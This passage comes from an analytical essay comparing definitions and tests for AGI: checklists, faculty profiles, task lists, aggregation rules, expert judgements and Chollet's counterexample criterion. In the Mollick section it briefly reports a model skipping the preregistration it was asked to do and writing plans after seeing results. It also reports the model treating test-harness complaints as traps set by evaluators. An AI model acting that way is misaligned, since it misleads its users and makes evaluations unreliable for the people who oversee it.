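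Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, finding an unstated rule is worth 4 points. Logical deduction and understanding what other people believe are worth 2 each, and planning and adapting to feedback are worth 1 each. In one sample question about what people believe, a can of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and the system has to say whether a shopper who has just picked it up is likely to know. There is no fixed set of questions. An evaluator works through the task descriptions, tries the system on examples or on the best tests available, awards points and adds them up. Different evaluators may therefore reach different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

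They gave GPT-4, from 2023, a total of 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, a total of 57%:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
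| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Hendrycks and colleagues give the same two totals on the definition's website, so their published scores for GPT-5 describe a model more than a year old.

The zero for memory storage means neither model could keep new information from one session to the next. The sample tasks are ordinary requests, such as summarising the ending of a novel draft the user shared yesterday, or formatting a balance sheet to match a standard agreed earlier in the week. Both models scored 4 for retrieval. They could quickly produce ideas and words from what they had learned in training, but they often made facts up.

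Even then, users could work around these weaknesses by pasting a whole project into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, or by connecting the model to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that a long context window is expensive and fails on tasks that accumulate weeks of material, and that searching a database is a poor replacement for a memory that develops with experience.

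This argument is strong when the workaround fails but weaker when it succeeds. If a system took notes so well that it could pick up any project after a month's break, it would pass the sample tasks for memory storage. It would be odd to refuse it the points for using notes, since many people rely on diaries to manage their lives.

### A profile with no total

Burnell and colleagues also start from research on the human mind, but their ten faculties differ from Hendrycks's ten domains. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition includes knowing how reliable one's own thinking is, and executive functions include planning and changing strategy. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

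Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, give speed a tenth of the total, while Burnell and colleagues want to measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Social skills have their own faculty in one list, while the other spreads them over several domains, with reading facial expressions under vision and inferring other people's beliefs under reasoning. Human psychology helps researchers draw up a list of abilities, but they can use it and still produce different lists.

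In the first step of Burnell and colleagues' procedure, the system attempts many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. In the second step, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. In the third, the evaluator works out what percentage of these adults the system beats. If 1,000 adults take the attention tasks and the system does better than 640 of them, it is at the 64th percentile for attention. The evaluator repeats this for every faculty and reports the ten results as a profile, with the uncertainty of each. The uncertainty can be large, because a system's performance on a complex task may vary a lot between attempts.

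Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile rather than adding the percentiles together. A system can be below the human median in at least one faculty, above it in all ten, or at the 99th percentile in all ten. They write that a system of the second kind matches at least half of the human sample.

That makes the second profile sound more ordinary than it is. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand would be above the median in all of them (0.5^10 ≈ 0.001). Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, only one adult in eleven would be above the median in all ten. A system could therefore fail this standard and still have abilities as even as most people's.

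The framework has so far produced tests, but the paper profiles only hypothetical systems. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. One winner, zxsimon, describes their entry in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*: two simple turn-based games that measure executive functions. In one, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm, and the goal changes halfway through. In the other, the player must work out which creatures beat which, and these relationships may later reverse.

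Some leading models did surprisingly badly at these games. A Claude Haiku model spent five days of game time on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, called this a critical mistake, and kept building because it had to finish what it had started. Five people tried the battle games, the harder of the two, and found them easy. This is enough to show that people can play them, but five people are far too few to calculate the percentiles that the framework requires. zxsimon also concedes that there is little evidence that doing well in the games predicts doing well in real work.

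### Eight tasks out of ten

As part of a bet made at the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up a list of ten tasks instead of abilities. Seven resemble things a capable person or professional might do. Four of these, involving a new film, a new novel, a long bug-free program and mathematical proofs, come from Marcus's earlier list of five. The other three are writing short biographies without inventing facts, learning an unfamiliar video game and writing a sound legal brief. The last three of the ten tasks are to produce, with little or no human help, a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Marcus and Brundage treat success on at least eight tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

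This rule is unusually clear about how much failure it allows, but it is harder to satisfy than it looks. A system that did all seven of the more ordinary tasks perfectly would still need one achievement at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, which very few people have ever managed. Reaching eight points is therefore much stronger evidence that a system is AGI than falling short is evidence that it is not. Marcus and Brundage may have intended this, since they present a score of eight as strong evidence and not as a definition.

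Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped write the Hendrycks definition but turned to the ten tasks when Nvidia's chief executive declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. The timing does not support this, since the bet that uses the ten tasks is older than the definition. But Forrester is right that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Someone who supports both standards should say which one a system has to meet, because a system with full marks on the Hendrycks list could easily fail to complete eight of the ten tasks.

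### What the aggregation rule decides

An aggregation rule combines several scores into one result, and the choice of rule can change the verdict even when everyone agrees on the scores. Suppose system A scores 95 out of 100 in nine domains and 5 in the tenth, while system B scores 80 in all ten. If the rule is to average the scores, A is closer to AGI, with 86 to B's 80. If the rule is to take the lowest score, B is closer, with 80 to A's 5.

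| Aggregation rule | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 86 | 80 | A |
| Minimum | 5 | 80 | B |
| Number of domains above 90 | 9 | 0 | A |
| Number of domains above 75 | 9 | 10 | B |
| Geometric mean | 71 | 80 | B |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a very low score lowers it much more than it lowers an ordinary average. The two rows that count domains use the same kind of rule, but moving the cut-off from 90 to 75 reverses the result. Before deciding which rule is correct, or whether such systems can be ranked at all, it helps to ask what the scores are for.

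Suppose each score is the percentage of tasks in that domain that the system completes. If every job needs only one of the ten abilities, and all ten are needed equally often, A succeeds in 86% of jobs and B in 80%, so the average is the right rule. If instead every job has ten steps, each needing a different ability, and one failed step ruins the job, A succeeds in about 3% of jobs (0.95 nine times over, multiplied by 0.05) and B in about 11%. Both fail most jobs, but B is more than three times as likely to succeed.

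Hendrycks and colleagues use the average but argue as though they preferred the minimum. They compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, and recommend publishing the full profile because the total can mislead. In their own scores, GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's, and GPT-5 has at least 9 points in three domains, while GPT-4 doesn't reach 9 in any. Yet both models have a minimum of zero. Looking only at the minimum would miss two years of rapid progress, but the total doesn't show that GPT-5 couldn't remember anything from the day before.

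However, a low score in one domain does not always matter so much. A deaf professor would lose most of the points for auditory processing and might total about 90%, the same as a system with perfect scores everywhere except memory storage. She can read what others hear and carry on with her work, while the system would have to start every project again each morning. None of the rules in the table takes into account whether other abilities can make up for a missing one.

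The minimum rule also allows a single bad test to decide the verdict. Suppose a system is as capable as a person in all ten domains, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, perhaps because of a poor harness. If the errors are independent, the system has about a 40% chance of failing at least one test and so being denied the title. If the rule requires only eight passes out of ten, that chance drops to about 1%. Allowing two failures is a sensible precaution against bad tests, but it also lets through a system with two real and serious gaps. One way to avoid this is to allow some failures but retest each failed domain with better methods, and to refuse the title if a retest confirms a large gap.

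### Are equal weights arbitrary?

Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. The choice of weights can change the score considerably. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20% and the other seven domains shared the rest, GPT-5 would score about 74% instead of 57%. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine shared the rest, it would score 44%. System A would also lose its lead over B on the average if its weak domain counted for a sixth of the total instead of a tenth.

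But the weights don't affect whether a system is AGI under this definition. Only a score of 100% counts, and as long as no weight is zero, a system can reach 100% only with full marks in every domain. The weights would matter if someone lowered the pass mark to, say, 90%. The objection does weaken claims like "GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI", which suggest a precision that the number doesn't have.

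Lowering the pass mark is tempting because 100% is demanding. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as the level of a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. Few well-educated adults would get full marks in calculus, art history, musical judgement and the speed tests. It would help to publish scores for a sample of such adults, as Burnell and colleagues propose to do for their framework. If the typical adult in the sample scored 85%, 100% would be the wrong pass mark for a definition based on matching a well-educated adult.

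### Does a theory of human abilities fit machines?

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory was meant to describe how people differ, so it may leave out something that everyone in the original studies had but an AI system lacks. The theory also allows psychologists to draw broad conclusions from short tests. If a woman can repeat eight digits backwards, a psychologist can infer that she will probably cope with other tasks that require holding information in mind, because the two have gone together in thousands of other people. A language model might repeat eighty digits backwards without giving us any reason to expect it to cope with those other tasks. Morris and colleagues think that researchers should check tests from psychology for this kind of problem before using them on machines.

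Burnell and colleagues reply that their list describes what a system can achieve, not how it works inside. They expect some features of human thinking to be irrelevant to machines, and note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving the world with lasers. Models also take in text directly, while people have to see it, hear it or feel it in braille. They require a model to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it, but not to read it the way a person does.

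This reply works well for negative verdicts. If a system can't remember a conversation from yesterday, it lacks something that people have, however its memory is organised. The reply works less well for positive verdicts, because inferring a good memory from good scores on some memory tasks still relies on a pattern found in people. Evaluators can make that inference more reliable by using tasks that differ widely in format and difficulty, as Burnell and colleagues suggest, and by checking whether scores on one kind of task predict scores on another in AI systems as well as in people. Tasks like those of Marcus and Brundage need less of this checking, because reliably following new films, for example, directly shows the ability to follow them, whatever theory of the mind is right.

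### Can developers train for the list?

Developers can train a system for the items on a list, just as they can for a single test. Hendrycks and colleagues accuse some companies of raising their scores by training on questions very similar or identical to those in a test. They advise evaluators to rephrase questions or write new ones of the same kind, and they define their domains by descriptions of tasks so that a system can't pass by memorising a particular set of questions. Burnell and colleagues want the questions kept private. Morris and colleagues suggest a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. Marcus and Brundage's criteria have some of this protection without extra measures, because a system can't have trained on a film released after its training ended.

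Training a system to meet the criteria on a list can still give it the abilities that the list was meant to measure. For example, if a developer trains a system to remember what its users tell it, and it then remembers new things for new users, it has acquired that ability. But a developer could train for each item separately and end up with something like MIRI's imaginary Kludge AI. This takes more work with a longer list, but it is still possible.

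For this reason, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, reject standard lists of tests as well as single tests. They point out that most tests measure a system at one moment, while the main feature of a general system is that it changes as it learns. They would measure how fast a system learns a new task, how much it retains, and how much its old knowledge helps. Someone who can drive a car, for example, should learn to drive a van quickly. They also think the right tests depend on who is asking, since a buyer wants to know whether a system can do a job and a developer wants to know what to improve.

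This criticism applies to any list that only measures existing skills, but adding learning to the list can meet it. Burnell and colleagues list learning as a separate faculty, and Marcus and Brundage include learning a new video game. Bieger and colleagues would presumably want learning to count for more than one item in ten. That would be reasonable, because a system would use learning to deal with everything the list leaves out.

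### Is a checklist just a threshold test in parts?

A checklist with a pass mark is formally a threshold test, because any rule that turns ten scores into a yes or a no could be written as a single procedure with a pass mark. If a company announced only that its system had passed the Marcus and Brundage list, readers would learn no more than if it had announced a pass on any other test.

Having ten sections can still make a pass much stronger evidence. Suppose a narrow system has a 50% chance of passing any one section by some trick. If the tricks for different sections are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about 0.1%, and its chance of passing at least eight is about 5%. If one trick works for every section, its chance of passing all ten is still 50%, and nine of the sections add nothing. So the value of a list depends on how different its items are. A list of ten kinds of written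 puzzle might be barely better than a single kind, since heavy training on written puzzles could help with all ten.

A checklist also leaves a record that people can use when they disagree about the verdict. Someone who thinks that Hendrycks and colleagues overrate speed can recalculate GPT-5's total without it. Someone who wants an assistant for long projects can ignore the total and look at the memory score. The record also shows which abilities are still unmeasured, and AGI Society notes that nobody has yet measured some of the proposed abilities in GPT-6 Astra. Readers can do none of this with a single pass or fail, or with a checklist whose evaluators publish only the verdict.

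## Can informed people simply judge it?

Some researchers think people can recognise AGI by weighing the evidence as a jury does. Jurors hear about fingerprints, alibis and witness statements, argue about them and decide whether they are convinced, without converting each piece of evidence into points. Doctors often do much the same when no single test is decisive, and weigh a patient's history, symptoms and scans together. Several of these researchers have already announced their conclusions about AGI.

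In a trial, though, the judge tells jurors how the law defines the offence, both sides present a case, and nobody with a stake in the outcome may sit on the jury. People who judge whether a system is AGI usually work without these safeguards, so the reliability of each person's judgement depends a lot on how they reach it.

### Looking for sparks in GPT-4

The best-known early example is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper that Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published in March 2023. They had spent months with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and concluded that it was a step towards AGI. The Decoder reported that they took AGI to mean a human-level system and saw GPT-4 as only the first step towards it.

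In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview, Bubeck explains that he and his colleagues set the usual benchmarks aside because the questions might have been in GPT-4's training data. The designers of BIG-bench, a collection of tests from Google, had hidden a code in it to reveal whether a model had been trained on it, and GPT-4 had learned the code. Exams for people had the weakness that Davis describes. GPT-4 beat every human user of a website that offers mock Amazon programming interviews, but those interviews are designed for people, who already have a working memory.

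The team therefore made up its own tasks. Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for diagrams in mathematical papers, because he was fairly sure nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online. It wrote code for an abstract but recognisable one. The team then deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times report. GPT-4 did so, which meant working out which remaining shape was the head. It also proved in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and explained how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, with the eggs in three rows on the book and the laptop on top of them.

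The team also looked for failures. In one puzzle, GPT-4 had to change a single digit in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, to reach a given total. If the total were 595, for example, a person could try the digits one by one and find that changing the 3 to a 4 works. GPT-4 picked a digit without trying any alternatives, got it wrong and then justified its mistake. Bubeck concluded that it couldn't plan ahead.

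Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" an example of big companies turning research papers into "PR pitches", and noted that its introduction describes its approach as subjective and informal. Microsoft, whose researchers wrote the paper, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, the developer of GPT-4. Outside researchers could not check the results because Microsoft had tested a more powerful version of GPT-4 than the one available to the public. GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn is still impressive, but a striking answer is weaker evidence when readers don't know how many other attempts failed.

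### The claim that AGI arrived in 2023

Later in 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further than Bubeck in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared current chatbots with ENIAC, which was built in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it to do many things. The chatbots invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but they could do tasks that their designers had never thought of.

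Agüera y Arcas and Norvig write that general intelligence calls for "a multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition", which seems to conflict with the title of their essay. They seem to mean that systems passed a threshold of generality while their competence was still rising. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Agüera y Arcas defended this view in September 2026. He considers the level of intelligence a separate dimension from generality. The first large language models were general though barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. He thinks a model must learn a great deal about the world to predict text, and that its users can then ask it for almost anything.

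The comparison with ENIAC is good if AGI means only generality. But if ENIAC had accepted any program and then got a third of its sums wrong, people might not have called it a general-purpose computer. Morris and colleagues made roughly this objection, and Marcus (2023) also rejected the claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*.

The essay usefully distinguishes two kinds of criticism. An empirical critic doubts that a method will work, and is proved wrong if a system built that way passes a well-made test. A prescriptive critic would refuse to call a system AGI even after it passed, because they think its developers built it the wrong way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive criticism, and say that if passing a test isn't enough, someone should improve the test.

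It isn't always easy to tell evidence about a system's intelligence from a complaint about how developers built it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to devour the entire internet. For anyone who shares Chollet's view that intelligence is efficient learning, the amount of training is part of what they want to measure, so Bach's point counts as evidence even though it looks like a complaint about how developers build models.

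### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in the journal *Nature*, make a more systematic case. The four of them work in philosophy, linguistics, data science and computer science. Johnson describes their argument for the University of California, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes passages from it, as do the philosophers who commented there. It goes roughly like this:

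1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. Individual people have general intelligence, yet no person is perfect or masters every field, and very few make revolutionary discoveries. General intelligence therefore can't require any of these.
3. It doesn't require a human-like brain, a body or the ability to set one's own goals either.
4. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No one test is decisive, but the evidence adds up. We should judge machines in the same way.
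5. Current language models converse well, perform at gold-medal level in olympiads, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, and show competent practical and creative reasoning. We credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.
6. Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in three tiers, which Johnson calls a cascade. Basic literacy and adequate conversation are at the bottom, expert performance is in the middle, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs are at the top. They think current models have reached the first two, and that the third is unnecessary because few humans reach it. Reaching each tier makes it more likely that a system is AGI, but no tier is a pass mark, and Chen and colleagues say that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

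They defend the exclusions with examples. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent. An oracle that never acted on its own but answered questions accurately would still be intelligent. People confidently state false memories, so making things up shouldn't disqualify a model. A chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good as one who took a year, so it doesn't matter that models need far more examples than children do.

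Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, replies that people usually ask for a body because they think a general intelligence has to adapt to feedback from its surroundings, which Hawking did all his life. Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it anthropocentric bias to require tasks that involve movement. They could reasonably limit the definition to tasks that don't involve movement, as many others have done, but someone who included movement wouldn't be showing bias.

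The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues against judging machines as we judge people, because knowing how a system came about should affect what we infer from its behaviour. In a grocery shop, he says, a quick look is enough to tell that something is fruit, but it would not be enough if you knew that many people had been working hard to make things that look like fruit. Maudlin seems right. Fairness requires us to demand the same degree of certainty about a machine as about a person, but reaching it may take more evidence for the machine.

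He also argues that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could in principle pass any typed test without being at all intelligent. This shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, but it matters less in practice because nobody could build the table. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^300 possible messages of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Even if only a tiny fraction of those messages made sense, there would be too many to store. A system that copes with a wide range of new questions must therefore be doing something other than looking up stored replies. Maudlin accepts that such a table couldn't exist, but replies that language models may be a smaller example of the same thing. To find out, we would have to test them on problems that their training didn't cover, or look at how they work.

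Even if Chen and colleagues' argument in *Nature* is right, it may not show that a system is AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the article, complains that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A system could be generally intelligent in the everyday sense and still fall short of what an investor or a government means by AGI.

### What the critics dispute

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing success on individual tasks with intelligence, and of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They accept that models have solved some open problems in mathematics, which Bubeck had said in 2023 would be a "very clean and clear demonstration", but this has not persuaded them that AGI has arrived.

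They first argue that developers can train for benchmarks. They cite medical studies in which models kept giving the right answer after researchers removed information needed to work it out, but became unstable after minor changes to the material. If a model can diagnose a patient without the scan, it is probably using some clue in the question. This is a good objection to relying on exam-style results, which make up much of the expert tier. It has less force against the whole cascade, because olympiads use new problems every year and a clue that helps with a medical quiz won't help there.

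Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite analyses from 2023 in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, and a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The analyses are too old to tell us much about 2026 models, and the forecast is not a measurement. Firms may also take years to reorganise around a capable system. Chen and colleagues would add that profitability doesn't define intelligence, and they have a point, since many intelligent people add nothing to national output.

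The last argument is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen, but few would say the pigeons understood what a person is. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a modern parallel in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models' ratings often agreed with people's, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings.

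That is the reply's strongest evidence, but it doesn't show that we need to look beyond behaviour. Overconfidence is itself behaviour, and the researchers found it by watching what the models did in harder cases. The reply's appeal to history has a similar problem. It relies on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. That definition doesn't mention how the agent achieves its goals.

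The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about what the word "AGI" should mean:

| Question in dispute | Fact or word? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can models handle problems unlike those in their training? | Fact | New problems, written after training ended |
| Do they notice when the evidence is too thin for an answer? | Fact | Repeating the news comparison with current models |
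| How often do they make errors that a competent person wouldn't? | Fact | Counting errors by both on the same work |
| How many such errors can an AGI make? | Word | Agreeing on a standard |
| Does an AGI have to set its own goals, or have a body? | Word | Agreeing on a definition |
| Does it have to reach its answers in the way people do? | Word | Agreeing on a definition |

Chen and colleagues could be wrong about what "AGI" means and still be right about how capable the models are. But if Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right about unfamiliar problems, the conclusion in *Nature* is doubtful even by its own definition, because many human tasks involve something unfamiliar.

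### Ethan Mollick tries out Claude Fable 5.2

In late 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch and asked in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, whether it was AGI. He first defined AGI, which many people who make this judgement never do, as a system "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he says, most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

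He then set the model some difficult tasks:

- Asked for the most impressive thing it could make for his readers, it produced a video using only code, which he thought was at the level of a human expert.
- It turned a tiny USB keyboard into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for this, so it read the code of the apps that control the keyboard, then wrote six games that worked first time.
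- Told to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 governments for the first issues, and put its own chance of success at 20% to 40%.
- It rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 as a website covering 35 major works.
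- It chose a research question, found the data and wrote a paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. Registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1.

Mollick found no major factual errors in the Auden site, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model offered confident readings of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It could fix each problem in minutes but found none of them itself. The research paper ran to 182 pages because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Mollick had asked it to register its plans in advance, but it did not, and it wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

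He judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". His comparisons support the "almost". He likens the business plan to good work from a team of MBA students, and says the paper is better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. Those are high standards, but the standard in his definition of AGI is most human experts.

Mollick also ended the business experiment before some of the hardest parts, finding customers and delivering what they bought, because he worried that the model would take people's money and give them little in return. Other evidence suggests that it might have run the business badly. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Fable 5.2 did poorly on Vending-Bench, a simulated business run by Andon Labs, where it paid suppliers 40% more for goods and had trouble with memory. But it also treated customer complaints and supplier failures as traps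 set by the testers, so we can't be sure that it would run a real business the same way.

Mollick had already used the phrase "jagged AGI" in One Useful Thing's *On Jagged AGI*, from April 2025, to describe OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, after the economist Tyler Cowen had declared o3 to be AGI. In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, it describes a system that is superhuman in enough areas to change how we work, but so unreliable that we often need human expertise to find out where it can help. By late 2026 Mollick no longer saw simple errors as the main problem, and was writing about taste and judgement instead. His label had stayed the same while the systems improved a great deal, so his list of shortcomings is more informative than his verdict.

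### A standing search for counterexamples

Chollet's criterion lies somewhere between a test and a judgement. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he writes that we will know AGI has arrived when "creating tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI" becomes "simply impossible". Anyone can propose a task, rather than choosing from a fixed list, and others can check whether people find it easy and the AI fails.

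He applied the criterion straight away. Although o3 had just done well on ARC-AGI-1, he did not think it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He also predicted that o3 would score under 30% on the upcoming second version of the test, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. Readers could check his judgement by looking at the puzzles o3 failed and by waiting for version 2, which did prove much too hard for the reasoning models of the time.

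The criterion has changed a little since then, at least in how people report it. In March 2026, TBPN Digest described it as the ARC Prize foundation running out of gaps to test. That is a weaker standard, because one organisation could run out of ideas while others still had some. That same month, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet argued that a true AGI shouldn't need task-specific human guidance when ordinary people manage without it. This matters because Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using a hand-designed harness, had scored 97.1% on a game its designers knew about and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

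A single counterexample can show that a system isn't AGI by this standard. A long search that finds none is some evidence that the system is AGI, though not proof. Suppose sceptics write 300 new tasks that people find easy, and a system solves every one. If 1% of the tasks that these sceptics tend to write were too hard for the system, it would have only about a 5% chance of solving all 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). We could therefore be fairly confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of such tasks. This is a weaker standard than "simply impossible", and cleverer sceptics might find more tasks that the system fails, but people could agree on such a figure before they started.

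They would also have to agree on which tasks are allowed. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is easy for regular humans and hard for AI, so Chollet's criterion, read literally, requires a robot. ARC Prize's benchmarks contain only tasks on a screen, which suggests he meant something narrower.

### How far to trust the judges

People readily see a mind behind fluent text. Marcus, quoted by R&D World, says that language models exploit the "Eliza effect", the tendency to credit programs with human-like abilities, named after the 1960s chatbot. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call the same danger the Chauncey Gardiner effect, after a film character whom people take seriously only because he looks like someone they should. The danger is greatest when a judge just chats with a system and forms an impression. It is smaller when the task has a result that someone can check, such as a keyboard that now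 plays games, or when the judge marks work without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it.

Many of the judges have an interest in the answer. Bubeck worked for OpenAI's largest partner, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, who have said that AGI is close or already here, lead companies that sell AI models and the chips they run on. Sceptics have interests too, though usually less money at stake. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) finds it "extraordinarily" vindicating that OpenAI's model builds the kind of symbolic world models he has promoted for years. He also complains that enthusiasts got to try Astra early and sceptics didn't. That is easy to fix, and companies that want outsiders to believe a favourable verdict should give some of their critics early access too.

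A judge's stake in the answer would matter less if we could find out who was wrong. An autopsy can show that a doctor missed a tumour, and DNA evidence has freed people whom juries convicted, but nobody has an equivalent check for AGI. Agüera y Arcas can say in 2026, as he did in 2023, that AGI had already arrived. No later failure by a chatbot would refute him, because he never claimed that the systems were reliable. Judges can reduce this problem by saying in advance what would change their minds, as Chollet did with his prediction about version 2, which anyone could have checked.

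Open-ended judgement is still good at finding problems nobody thought to test for. Mollick didn't set out to measure whether a model stops adding to a paper at the right point, and he discovered the problem only because he had 182 pages to read. This ability might fit under faculties on Burnell and colleagues' list, such as planning or metacognition, but someone would have to think of testing it first. Now that Mollick has seen the failure, a test designer could ask other models to shorten an overlong paper and have editors compare the results with cuts made by people.

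## What has to be fixed before a verdict can be checked?

In late 2026 Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, while Agüera y Arcas held that much weaker systems were already AGI by 2023. Nobody can tell which of them is right without agreement on what the word requires and how to check that a system meets it. Arguing about what AGI really means has not produced that agreement. Another approach is to list what a definition has to do and see which definitions can do it.

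### Criteria for a definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of work explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that suits a purpose. One of his examples was "fish", a word people once used for more or less anything that lived in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which covers cod but not whales, because they could say far more that was true of all the animals it covered. The new concept was more useful for zoology, but that didn't mean sailors had been wrong about the meaning of "fish".

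Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (meaning that it supports many general statements) and as simple as the other requirements allow. These requirements can conflict. A definition of AGI that included chess engines might be exact, but it would be too far from what people mean by the term. Defining AGI as "as clever as a person" keeps that meaning but is hardly more exact than the term itself.

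In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the management researcher J. E. Aguilera Briones applies this method to AGI. He chooses adjudication as the purpose, so independent and competent people should be able to use the definition to settle whether a given system qualifies, even if some of those involved stand to gain from the answer. Other purposes would call for other definitions. A regulator who wants an early warning would accept some false alarms, and colleagues who only need a shared vocabulary can tolerate some vagueness. A definition that scores low in this framework is therefore bad at settling disputes, but it may still describe intelligence well.

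Aguilera Briones rates each definition high, partial or low on five questions:

- Can it be tested? A high score requires a test or threshold whose result other people could reproduce. A definition that no system could fail scores low.
- Does it require breadth? It must either fix a range of different domains in advance or require the system to cope with conditions it was not prepared for. It scores low if the person making the claim can pick the tasks.
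- Does it say whether autonomy counts? Yes and no are equally good answers. Silence scores low, because an adjudicator wouldn't know whether to count work that a system did only when prompted.
- Is the comparison class exact? "Better than a human" scores low, because it doesn't say which human.
- Is the rule stable over time? A high score requires a threshold set in advance, a record of every change, and old results that people can still interpret afterwards.

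He does not add up the ratings, which avoids the problems with aggregation rules. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict and who certifies it.

He then groups definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, and scores one example of each. A sixth position is that no single definition is possible or desirable. To show how the choice of family affects the verdict, he uses the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

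| Family and example | Testable | Broad | Autonomy | Comparison class | Stable | Verdict on the claim |
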